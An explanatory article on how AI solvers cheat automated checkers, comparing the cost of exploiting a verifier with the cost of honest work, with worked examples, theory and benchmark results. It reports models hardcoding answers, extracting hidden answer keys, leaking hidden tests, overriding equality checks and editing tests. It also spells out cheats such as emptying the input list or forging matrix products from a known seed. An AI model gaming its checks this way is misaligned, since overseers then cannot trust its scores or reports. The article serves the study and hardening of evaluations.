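# The cost of cheating a checker and the cost of honestly solving the task

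## What checkers do and what it means to cheat one

In artificial intelligence, a checker is whatever decides whether a piece of work passes. It can be a program that runs tests on submitted code, a language model that grades an essay, a judge in a debate, or software that checks a mathematical proof line by line. Research papers usually call it a "verifier" or a "grader". Developers use checkers to train AI models and to measure what the finished models can do. The solver is the model or agent whose work the checker examines.

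A solver can pass a checker by doing the task or by submitting something that satisfies the checker but leaves the task undone. The second kind of submission is a cheat, also commonly called a "reward hack", "exploit" or "accepted error". Both routes take attempts, computation or skill. Which route takes less depends on the checker as well as the task, so checker designers have some control over it.

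### Training against a checker

Cheating matters most in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A language model produces several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The checker scores each answer, often with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, more of the model's answers pass.

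In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with the recent progress of reasoning models. According to Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the method maximises the probability that the checker accepts an answer, averaged over the prompts and over the answers the model tends to give. Correctness affects this quantity only to the extent that the checker accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.

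### Four kinds of checker

The usual checker for code is a set of unit tests, which run the submission on chosen inputs and compare each output with the expected one. Similarly, a script can check a maths problem by comparing the final answer with an answer key. These checks are fast, but they cover only what their author thought to include. Alperen Keles, a blogger on software verification, illustrates this by asking whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

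Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving medical advice, have no such test. For these, developers use a reward model, which is a network trained on examples of better and worse answers to output a score, or they ask a general-purpose language model to judge the answer against a list of criteria. These checkers can handle almost any text, but they make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared model judges with the majority vote of a reference panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76 to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92%.

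In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a human or machine judge that knows less than they do. Each model can point out flaws in the other's argument, which is meant to help the judge recognise flaws it could not have found alone.

Proof checkers such as Lean check mathematical proofs and proofs that software is correct. The solver writes its proof in a formal language, which Asterisk magazine likens to computer code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules. A proof checker "cannot be flattered", according to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), but it can certify a proof of the wrong statement if someone made a mistake translating the problem into the formal language.

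### One task, two ways to pass

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts any list of numbers into ascending order, and the checker runs the function on three fixed lists: [3, 1, 2], [9, 4] and [7, 5, 7]. The model can write a sorting routine, which takes perhaps ten lines, or a three-entry table that stores the correct output for each test list, such as [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. Both submissions get full marks, but only the routine can sort a list that isn't in the table, such as [2, 1].

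Moya and colleagues would class the table as a hack, which they define as an incorrect response that the checker accepts. *Trust but Verify* (2026) applies older terms from the theory of interactive proofs to language models. A checker is complete if honest work can always pass, and sound if flawed work cannot. The test with three lists is complete because every working sorting routine passes it, but unsound because the table passes too.

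Real models have produced answers similar to the three-entry table. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, sometimes returned a list instead, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound." A checker that tests only whether the submission labels the given trains correctly will pass the list. Helff and colleagues caught these lists by renaming the trains, because a rule about red cars still works after the renaming but a list that mentions train 0 fails.

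Some cheats also produce a correct answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts it as cheating when a model improves its result "by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment" or by using strategies that the task disallows. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol once extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and an answer obtained that way may well be right. The blogger Beren notes that a checker of final answers gives the same score to an honest derivation and a stolen answer key. A definition of cheating that covers only wrong answers is therefore too narrow, and what counts as a cheat depends on the purpose of the task. For example, most programming languages have a built-in sorting command, and a one-line submission that calls it is good engineering in a company but a cheat in an exercise on algorithms.

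### Cheap to check, cheap to cheat

The example involves three costs, and people often confuse them. The cost of checking is what it takes to score one submission. The solve cost is what a given solver needs, on average, to pass by doing the task. The exploit cost is what the same solver needs to pass by cheating. (Exploit cost divided by solve cost is the cost ratio, which is above 1 when honest work is cheaper.)

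It is tempting to assume that a task which is easy to check must be hard to fake. But consider three checkers for the sorting function, each of which a computer can run in a fraction of a second:

| What the checker does | Cheapest way to pass without sorting |
|---|---|
| Runs three fixed lists and compares the outputs with stored answers | A table of three answers |
| Runs 1,000 random lists and tests that each output is in ascending order | Return an empty list every time |
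| Runs 1,000 random lists and tests that each output is in ascending order and has the same items as the input | No fake output works; the solver has to interfere with the test itself |

Switching to random lists defeats the table but allows an even shorter cheat, returning an empty list, which counts as being in order. Comparing the output's items with the input's prevents this too. Across the three rows, the cost of checking stays tiny, while the exploit cost rises from almost nothing to possibly more than the cost of writing a sorting routine.

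If the test program gives a submission its only copy of the input list, the submission can delete everything in the list and return it. The program then compares an empty output with an empty input and reports a pass. Keeping a separate copy prevents this cheat and adds almost no work to each check, but a designer who doesn't think of it will have a checker that looks just as strict and can be cheated with two lines of code.

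The solve cost can also change while the other costs stay the same. If the task is a hard problem instead of sorting, such as finding the shortest route through fifty cities, and the checker still uses three fixed inputs with stored answers, the honest program is much harder to write. The table is no harder to write than before, provided the solver can read the answers. If the tests are hidden, the solver has to find them first, which raises the exploit cost but doesn't make it prohibitive. In another of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In the extreme case, the task can't be solved honestly. Beren describes a case at OpenAI in which the files an agent needed were missing from its working environment, so cheating was the only way to get any reward.

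### Verifier's law and its gap

The better-known comparison is between the effort of checking an answer and the effort of solving the task. The usual reference for it is an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. An answer key or a good set of test cases, prepared in advance, can make a slow check fast.

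Wei draws "verifier's law" from this, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. He names five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates tightly with the quality of the solution ("low noise"), and the score ranks solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made much the same argument in November 2025. The success of RLVR in mathematics and code fits the law well.

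The essay leaves out how much effort it takes to produce a submission that passes without solving the task. "Low noise" comes closest, but noise suggests random errors that average out over many samples. Cheats don't average out, because a solver that has found one can use it again.

*Odds Law* (2026) models a checker that accepts correct answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by β/α, so if β is 0.99 and α is 0.01, the odds become 99 times better. But α is an average over wrong answers that arise without regard to the checker. When a solver searches for wrong answers that the checker accepts, the relevant figure is the worst-case acceptance rate. If the solver finds a single wrong answer that always passes, that rate is 1, the multiplier drops to 0.99, and a pass is no evidence that the answer is correct.

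Wei's "low noise" property may already cover this, if the correlation has to hold over every submission a solver could make. But then nobody can tell whether a task has the property without first finding out how hard its checker is to cheat, and the essay gives no way to do that.

His own main example, AlphaEvolve, shows the difficulty. It is a Google system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs, which are kept or discarded according to an automatic score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system would find loopholes in the scoring. For example, a check might test a condition only at sample points when the condition should have held everywhere.

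One of the 67 problems came from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be easy to check by measuring distances. With a careless score, it would also be easy to fake by crowding vertices together until the distances hardly differ. Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding would not improve the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, but none in which every vertex has four, and a genuine counterexample may not exist.

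### What cheats do to training and to test scores

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that passes the checker, including cheating. Suppose 40% of a model's answers pass at some point in training and a tenth of those are cheats, so 36% of all answers are correct. Later, 60% pass but half of those are cheats, so only 30% of all answers are correct. The reward has risen by half while the model has become worse at the task. Many papers, including *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, use the term "reward hacking" only for this pattern over a training run, while others apply it to a single submission that cheats.

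Moya and colleagues show why the pattern can reinforce itself. Cheats influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share tends to grow further, although other effects of training can outweigh this. They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and scores would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it requires outside information, such as an audit of a sample of the accepted answers. Beren concludes that "hacking" is a misleading word here, because training did find the maximum of the reward it was given and the fault lies in the reward.

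The best evidence that the checker itself is responsible comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the train puzzles and varied only the checker. When the checker checked only the labels, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero when the checker renamed the trains. This is one narrow kind of puzzle, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result with model judges. Under GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the reference panel's scores levelled off, whereas the two stayed close under the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

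Testing doesn't reinforce any behavior, but a cheat still counts as a pass and inflates the score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited the attempts of 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the cheated passes. The distortion can be far larger. METR summarizes a model's skill as a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours with cheats counted as successes, and METR considers neither number a robust measurement. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat much more than others. In tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, the rate ranged from 0.8% of scenarios for one model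 to 62.8% for another (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

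## Putting the two costs on one scale

A solver rarely passes on every try, so a pass usually costs more than one attempt. Suppose each attempt costs k and passes with probability p, independently of the others. The solver then needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a pass is k/p. If an attempt costs $2 and one in four passes, a pass costs $8 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare what a correct answer costs from different language models. If a model never succeeds, p is zero and the cost is infinite.

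The formula works for both routes. For the solve cost, p is the honest solve rate, which is the share of attempts in which a solver told to do the task passes. For the exploit cost, p is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a solver told to cheat passes by cheating. The cost ratio follows:

cost ratio = (k/p when cheating) ÷ (k/p when doing the task)

Suppose an honest attempt costs $4 and passes half the time, while a cheating attempt costs 10 cents and passes once in a hundred tries. The solve cost is $8, the exploit cost is $10 and the cost ratio is 1.25. Honest work is slightly cheaper per pass, although a single honest attempt costs forty times as much as a cheating one.

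The formula can mislead when attempts are not independent, and they often aren't, because a solver that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. It can also mislead when applied to a pass rate averaged across tasks. If a solver passes 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half, its average pass rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per pass. But the easy tasks need about 1.1 attempts and the hard ones 10, for an average of about 5.6. It is safer to calculate k/p for each task and then average the results.

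Both costs also have to be in the same unit. Dollars are convenient because they can cover computation, fees and human time. But if solving the task honestly takes mostly computation and cheating takes mostly a programmer's time, the ratio of the two costs will shift whenever the price of either resource changes.

### Finding a cheat and using it again

The formula assumes that a solver must find a new cheat for every task, but many cheats can be reused. Once a solver knows that an empty list passes the sorting test, it can return an empty list on the next task at almost no cost. The exploit cost therefore consists of a discovery cost, F, which the solver pays once to find the cheat, and a reuse cost, m, which it pays each time it applies the cheat to another task. F is itself k/p. If each search costs $6 and succeeds once in a hundred times, finding the cheat costs $600 on average.

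Let s be the solve cost of one task. Doing N tasks honestly costs N × s, while finding the cheat and using it N times costs F + N × m. Cheating is cheaper when

F + N × m < N × s, or N > F/(s − m).

This only makes sense if s is larger than m. If applying the cheat costs at least as much as doing the task, cheating never saves anything, however many tasks there are.

Suppose a company uses a model to fix small software bugs. An honest fix costs $2.50, finding a way to fool the tests costs $600, and each use of that method costs 50 cents. These prices are also invented. Cheating breaks even at 600/(2.50 − 0.50), or 300 tasks.

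| Number of tasks | Total cost of honest work | Total cost of cheating | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $600.50 | 240 |
| 100 | $250 | $650 | 2.6 |
| 300 | $750 | $750 | 1 |
| 3,000 | $7,500 | $2,100 | 0.28 |

As the number of tasks grows, the ratio keeps falling towards m/s, which is 0.2 here. Someone who studied this checker on a single task would conclude that cheating costs 240 times as much as honest work, which would be badly wrong for a training run with thousands of tasks. When tasks are harder to solve honestly, cheating becomes the cheaper option after fewer tasks. If an honest fix cost $60.50 and the other prices stayed the same, cheating would be cheaper after ten tasks. A solver that learns the cheat from another solver has no discovery cost.

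### Why training mostly ignores effort

So far, the solver has borne the cost of its attempts. A company buying answers does bear that cost, but a model in reinforcement learning usually doesn't. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that standard training gives a correct answer of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) the same reward as one of 2,000.

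Cost still matters because it affects which answers the model produces, and training can only reinforce those. A solution that needs forty correct steps in a row will turn up less often than a trick that needs one. Suppose that early in training one answer in 20 is a successful cheat and one in 1,000 is a correct solution. Training will then reinforce the cheat 50 times as often, even if the cheat uses more tokens. The comparison therefore depends on how likely the model is to produce each kind of answer, and k is no longer needed.

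That probability is how often the model tries the cheat unprompted and succeeds. It differs from the attack success rate because nobody tells the model to cheat in an ordinary training run. A model could succeed at every cheat it was told to attempt and still never try one during training.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a comparison of this kind. In one of their tasks, a model has to decide whether a program contains a bug. It earns a reward b for answering "correct", which the checker doesn't verify, and a reward r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. If the program does have a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. Their simplest prediction, which leaves out effort, is that the model stays honest if p × r is greater than b. Across logic puzzles, code and school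 mathematics, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs that started slightly below it also stayed honest, because p rose during training.

Developers can penalize effort by subtracting a little reward for every token. This brings k back into the comparison, but it doesn't necessarily favor honesty, since a three-entry table is shorter than a sorting routine. Such penalties are also hard to control. When Lee and colleagues applied even a very small length penalty to a model's wrong answers, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 89% to 66% over 1,200 training steps, and its average answer shrank from about 5,600 tokens to 900. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, one run stayed accurate and another collapsed. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes a less direct method, in which several problems share one token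 limit. Extra reasoning then lowers the model's reward only if it leaves no room for another answer.

### Why a checker has no cost ratio of its own

A checker's robustness depends on the solver as well as the checker, because both the solve cost and the exploit cost vary with the solver. Erol and colleagues estimated solve costs for models of 2024 and early 2025. A correct two-digit addition cost $0.000048 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and $0.019 with OpenAI's o1, about 400 times as much. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the small model was more expensive, at $15.33 compared with $2.85 for o1. (These figures assume that a human expert does the problem wherever that is cheaper.) Exploit costs should also vary between models. A more capable model may well find both solutions and cheats more cheaply, but there is no general reason to expect the two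 costs to fall at the same rate.

The effort needed to cheat also depends on whether the solver can read the checker's code. If it can, a checker-aware attack may take a fraction of the effort that the same model would need if it had to guess what the code tests.

The budget can reverse the comparison even for a single solver on the same test. In the earlier example, an honest attempt cost $4, a cheating attempt cost 10 cents, and honest work was cheaper on average. A solver with only $1 can't afford an honest attempt, but it can try to cheat ten times. The chance of at least one pass in T tries is 1 − (1 − p)^T, a formula that *Odds Law* also uses, so ten tries at 1% give a chance of nearly 10%. With $4, the solver can make either one honest attempt, with a 50% chance of passing, or forty cheating attempts, with a 33% chance of at least one pass. If the designer allows only one submission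 per task, those chances become 50% and 1%.

A claim about the cost ratio needs to specify the budget, the tasks and how many there are, and the solver and what it knows about the checker.

### Checking a matrix product

For most checkers, nobody can calculate the exploit cost because nobody can list all the cheats. Matrix multiplication is a rare case where theorems provide most of what the calculation requires.

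An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers. Multiplying two of them, A and B, by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check a claimed product, C. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and tests whether this equals C multiplied by r. Each of these three multiplications takes about n² steps, so a round of checking does too.

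A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, it differs from the true product in at least one entry, say in row i and column j. Switching the j-th item of any list r between 0 and 1 changes the i-th number in the comparison by exactly the size of the error, so C can't pass with both the old list and the new one. All the possible lists form pairs like this, and a wrong C passes with at most one list in each pair, so it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. With a new random list each time, it passes all t rounds with probability at most 1/2^t.

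The solve cost is also roughly known. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026, which puts the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4. According to the preprint, the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an algorithm with this exponent. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows for large n, so an algorithm that achieves it isn't necessarily fast on a real computer.

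Now let a solver guess, and let it resubmit as often as it likes. Each submission takes about n² steps, since the solver has to write out n² numbers. With t rounds of checking, it needs at least 2^t submissions on average, so the exploit cost is at least 2^t × n². Ignoring constant factors, the cost ratio is at least

(2^t × n²) ÷ n^2.25 = 2^t ÷ n^0.25.

If n is 1,000,000, then n^0.25 is about 31.6. With five rounds, 2^t is 32, so guessing takes about as much work as honest multiplication. With ten rounds, guessing takes about 32 times as much work, and with twenty rounds, about 33,000 times as much. Checking for twenty rounds takes 20n² steps, which is still fewer than the 31.6n² steps of honest multiplication.

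An honest solver using the schoolbook method takes n³ steps, and the checker needs twenty rounds to make cheating take as much work. If the solver has a faster honest algorithm, the checker needs fewer rounds. The estimate also overstates the cheat's chances. A product with a single wrong entry passes half the time, but a solver that hasn't done the multiplication is unlikely to come that close, and most guesses would pass far less often.

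Guessing also involves no discovery work that could be spread over many tasks. A lucky guess for one pair of matrices doesn't help with the next pair, so the ratio is the same for one product as for a million.

All this depends on the solver not knowing the random lists in advance. If the checker's random number generator always starts from the same seed and the solver has read the code, the solver can compute A × B × r in about n² steps, write the result into one column of C where r has a 1, and fill the rest of C with zeros. This matrix passes the round every time. A similar construction works for five known lists and takes about 5n² steps, or a sixth of the honest work. Adding rounds would help only slowly, because the work of cheating now grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of doubling with each one. At about 32 rounds, cheating and checking would each take as much work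 as computing the product honestly.

### When scoring can reward honest effort

Guessing a matrix is one way to cheat one test. Many checkers measure several things, and a solver can use a different shortcut for each. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an evaluator can choose a scoring rule that makes honest effort the best strategy. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the effort, only measurable results such as grades.

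Their main example is a student who can study, cheat in the exam or copy the homework. An hour of study raises the exam and homework results by 2 units each. An hour of cheating raises the exam result by 3, and an hour of copying raises the homework result by 3. On either piece of work alone, the shortcut beats studying. But to match an hour of study on both, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so the ratio of the shortcut cost to the honest cost is 4/3.

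The teacher can use this to make studying the best choice. Suppose the final grade is a weighted average of the exam and homework results. If they count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. If only the exam counts, an hour of study still adds 2 points, but an hour of the exam shortcut adds 3. In this simple version, studying is the best choice whenever the exam's share of the grade is between one third and two thirds.

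If each shortcut gained 5 units an hour instead of 3, the student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying. No weighting would then make studying the best choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this in general. They define the "substitutability" of an action as the least total effort, in any mix of actions, that does at least as well on every measured result as one unit of effort on that action. It can't exceed 1, because an action can always replace itself. If it is 1, rewarding some weighted sum of the results makes it optimal for a person to put all their effort into that action. If it is below 1, no scoring rule that rewards better results can get the person to put any effort into it. To get honest work, the cost ratio of cheating to honest work must therefore be at least 1, where the cost of cheating is the least effort that any combination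 of cheats needs to match honest work on everything the evaluator measures.

The sorting checker from the previous section works for a similar reason. An empty list passes the test for ascending order, and the unchanged input passes the test for matching items, but neither passes both. A sorting routine passes both with no extra work. An additional test is most useful when honest solutions already pass it and the known cheats don't.

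The theorem assumes that effort is limited or has a constant cost per unit, that the person divides it in the best way, and that the evaluator knows how much each action contributes to each result. It also assumes constant or diminishing returns to effort. A cheat that takes effort to discover breaks this last assumption, because the solver may search for a long time with no result and then pass every task with almost no effort. The model therefore suits shortcuts that take effort each time better than software exploits.

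Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open what happens when the outcome is only pass or fail, as it is with many checkers. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass/fail decisions, including cases where people don't fully know the rule. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes an extension to several rounds, in which real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming doesn't. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of desirable behavior. A reusable exploit may give cheating the advantage instead, since the exploit carries over while each new task still needs its own solution.

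Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a related economic model. They prove that an AI agent with limited computation will put too little effort into any quality that the evaluation doesn't measure, and they call reward hacking a structural result and not a correctable bug. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that each quality takes separate effort, so work on an unmeasured quality never improves a measured one. In the classroom example, studying improves both results. Programming tasks include both kinds of quality. A correct sorting routine does well even on tests that the designer never wrote, but clear comments don't help it pass any test.

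### The cost to break a system

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. A system with a cost to break of $1,000 can safely protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided, as a footnote adds, that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. This is the break-even formula with F = $1,000, a gain of $100 per use and no reuse cost. Schechter suggested estimating the cost to break by offering rewards for flaws, and Lie and Satyanarayanan, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, proposed a framework based on public challenges.

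The cost to break a system is the minimum over everyone who might attack it, while an exploit cost is specific to one solver. A checker that an expert can defeat for $1,000 may be impossible for a weak model to defeat at any price. The cost to break is still useful as a floor on the exploit cost, but dividing it by a weaker solver's solve cost wouldn't give a meaningful cost ratio.

The measure also leaves out the effort of doing the task honestly. A thief compares the cost of the attack with the value of the loot, and Schechter assumes that a thief who expects to lose money will stay away. A solver facing a checker usually gets the same reward for cheating as for doing the task, so the choice depends on which takes less effort. If training doesn't penalize effort, the model may use any cheat it can produce, however much effort the cheat takes.

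Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, extended the idea to thieves who use the same flaw against one victim after another. Each time the thief uses the flaw, the defenders notice and repair it with probability d. The thief can expect 1/d uses, so doubling d halves the expected profit from the flaw.

The same reasoning changes the break-even formula for cheats. If a cheat lasts 1/d tasks on average, its discovery cost adds d × F to each task, and the full cost of cheating on a task is m + d × F. Cheating is cheaper than honest work only if d is below (s − m)/F. For the company with the bug-fixing model, that limit is 2/600, or 1 in 300. If the company blocks the cheat more often than once in 300 uses, cheating costs more than honest work, provided each new cheat costs as much to find as the last.

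Schechter and Smith also consider thieves who automate the attack and hit many targets before anyone can issue a repair. The risk of being detected on each use then protects targets much less. Training runs can have the same problem, because a checker may score thousands of answers before a person looks at any of them.

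## Estimating each cost in practice

Except in special cases such as matrix multiplication, researchers have to estimate both costs by experiment. In the most direct experiment, they give one model the same task twice, once with instructions to solve it and once with instructions to cheat, and compare the cost of passing the checker each way.

### Solving and cheating with the same model

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, ran three models this way on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Each model attempted every task three times in each of four conditions. In one condition, it had to do the task honestly. In the other three, it had to get full marks without doing the task, with either no help, descriptions of eight publicly known exploits, or the checker's code to read. The table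 gives the share of attempts that succeeded on the original checkers.

| Model | Solving honestly | Cheating without help | Cheating with known exploits | Cheating with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

If a cheating attempt costs as much as an honest one, the cost ratio is the honest solve rate divided by the attack success rate. Without help, that gives 3.5 for Gemini, 2.1 for Sol and 1.3 for Opus. With the checker's code, all three ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so honest work loses nearly all its advantage. The two kinds of attempt rarely cost the same, so the experimenter should also record the tokens, tool calls or dollars each uses.

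The condition with known exploits comes close to measuring the reuse cost, because someone else has already done most of the work of finding the exploits. Sol needed about 2.3 attempts per successful cheat without descriptions of the exploits and 1.1 with them. Gemini's success rate didn't change, so a published cheat is not necessarily easy for every solver to use.

Averages over a whole benchmark hide differences between tasks. If Sol had the same 43.5% chance of cheating without help on every task, three attempts per task would produce at least one cheat on 82% of the tasks. The actual figure was 68.6%, so the cheats were concentrated on some of the tasks. Three attempts are too few to calculate a separate cost for each task, since a task on which all three attempts to cheat failed would get an infinite exploit cost.

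The result also depends on the token limit for each attempt. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes a system for finding exploitable flaws in the software of AI agents, counts the input and output tokens of every model call. OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded on 38.4% of its tasks with the default limit and on 45.8% with four times as many tokens. If Codex used its full allowance both times, it used more than three times as many tokens per success with the higher limit. Testing only a generous limit will therefore overestimate the exploit cost.

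The cost of discovering a cheat and the cost of reusing it also need separate estimates. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines how a dishonest provider could pad its bills with fabricated reasoning. One way of forging text that passes the checks can cost more per request than honest reasoning. But the provider can also train a small model once to produce the forgeries, and each one is then cheap. Someone who estimated only the first method's cost would wrongly conclude that the cheat is unprofitable.

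Models don't always follow instructions, which distorts both runs. A model told to cheat may solve the task honestly. In a separate audit of 1,860 tasks, Zeng and colleagues told three models to cheat and collected 4,848 passing attempts. A model judge classified a quarter of them as honest solutions, so counting every pass as a cheat would have overstated the attack success rate by a third.

A model told to solve the task may also cheat. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt didn't warn against it. He therefore counts only clean passes in the solve rate. Counting all passes would have understated the cost of honest work by 37%. His strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% without lowering the solve rate, which suggests that the honest run should always include a warning. Zeng and colleagues didn't use a judge in their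 honest condition, so some of the passes in the "Solving honestly" column may be cheats.

Both runs also need the same passing mark. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, Zeng and colleagues counted an honest pass at a reward of 0.95 or higher, which means the program is correct and runs at least 95% as fast as the reference program. They counted a cheat only at a reward of 10 or higher, so dividing one rate by the other would overstate the cost of a cheat that only just passes.

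Instructing a model to cheat measures how well it can cheat, not how often it does so unasked. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained four open models on examples of exploits and tested them on new kinds of exploit. When asked to look for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did in fewer than 5%.

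### Tasks that nobody can solve

To find out how often a model cheats without being asked, researchers can give it tasks that it can't pass honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the unit tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that squares a number, for example, a changed test might expect 5 when the input is 2. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test expects a different result for the same input. The researchers instruct the model to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating.

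A language model wrote the changes, and some failed to make the task impossible. For the 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct fix and an empty submission against the changed tests. They threw out any task where either one passed. They couldn't check the 103 programming-contest problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

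OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Its methods included returning an object that compares as equal to any text, which satisfies two contradictory tests. Results for newer models come from Anthropic's own set of impossible programming tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of these tasks, or 37.5% when the prompt warned against it. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% without the warning and 20.0% with it.

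Small changes to the prompt can affect the cheating rate more than the choice of model does. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it end the run by asking for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. A cheating rate measured this way therefore describes the model and prompt together.

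The cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't directly measure the cost ratio. The cost of honestly solving an impossible task is infinite, so the ratio of cheating cost to solving cost is zero whether the cheat takes ten tokens or a million. A model that cheats half the time on impossible tasks might never cheat on a task it can solve.

Some of the passes may not be dishonest in any ordinary sense. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) notes that in many of them the agent corrected the faulty test, which goes against the instructions but is arguably what a user would want. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids obviously impossible tasks because an agent may conclude that the assignment is broken and try to repair it.

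Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were easy in their original form, although they had expected more cheating on harder tasks. They suggest that an agent has to understand a large body of code before it can cheat in it. If so, the exploit cost on such tasks rises with difficulty, unlike the cost of writing a table of three stored answers.

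### How early a response could have passed

A third method is to look for signs of effort within a single response. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but a model that has found a shortcut may reach its answer long before its written reasoning ends. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means "area under the curve").

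TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the reward. For mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their rewards. Let r(x) be the expected reward when the model has to answer after a fraction x of its reasoning. The score is the area under the curve of r:

TRACE score = ∫₀¹ r(x) dx

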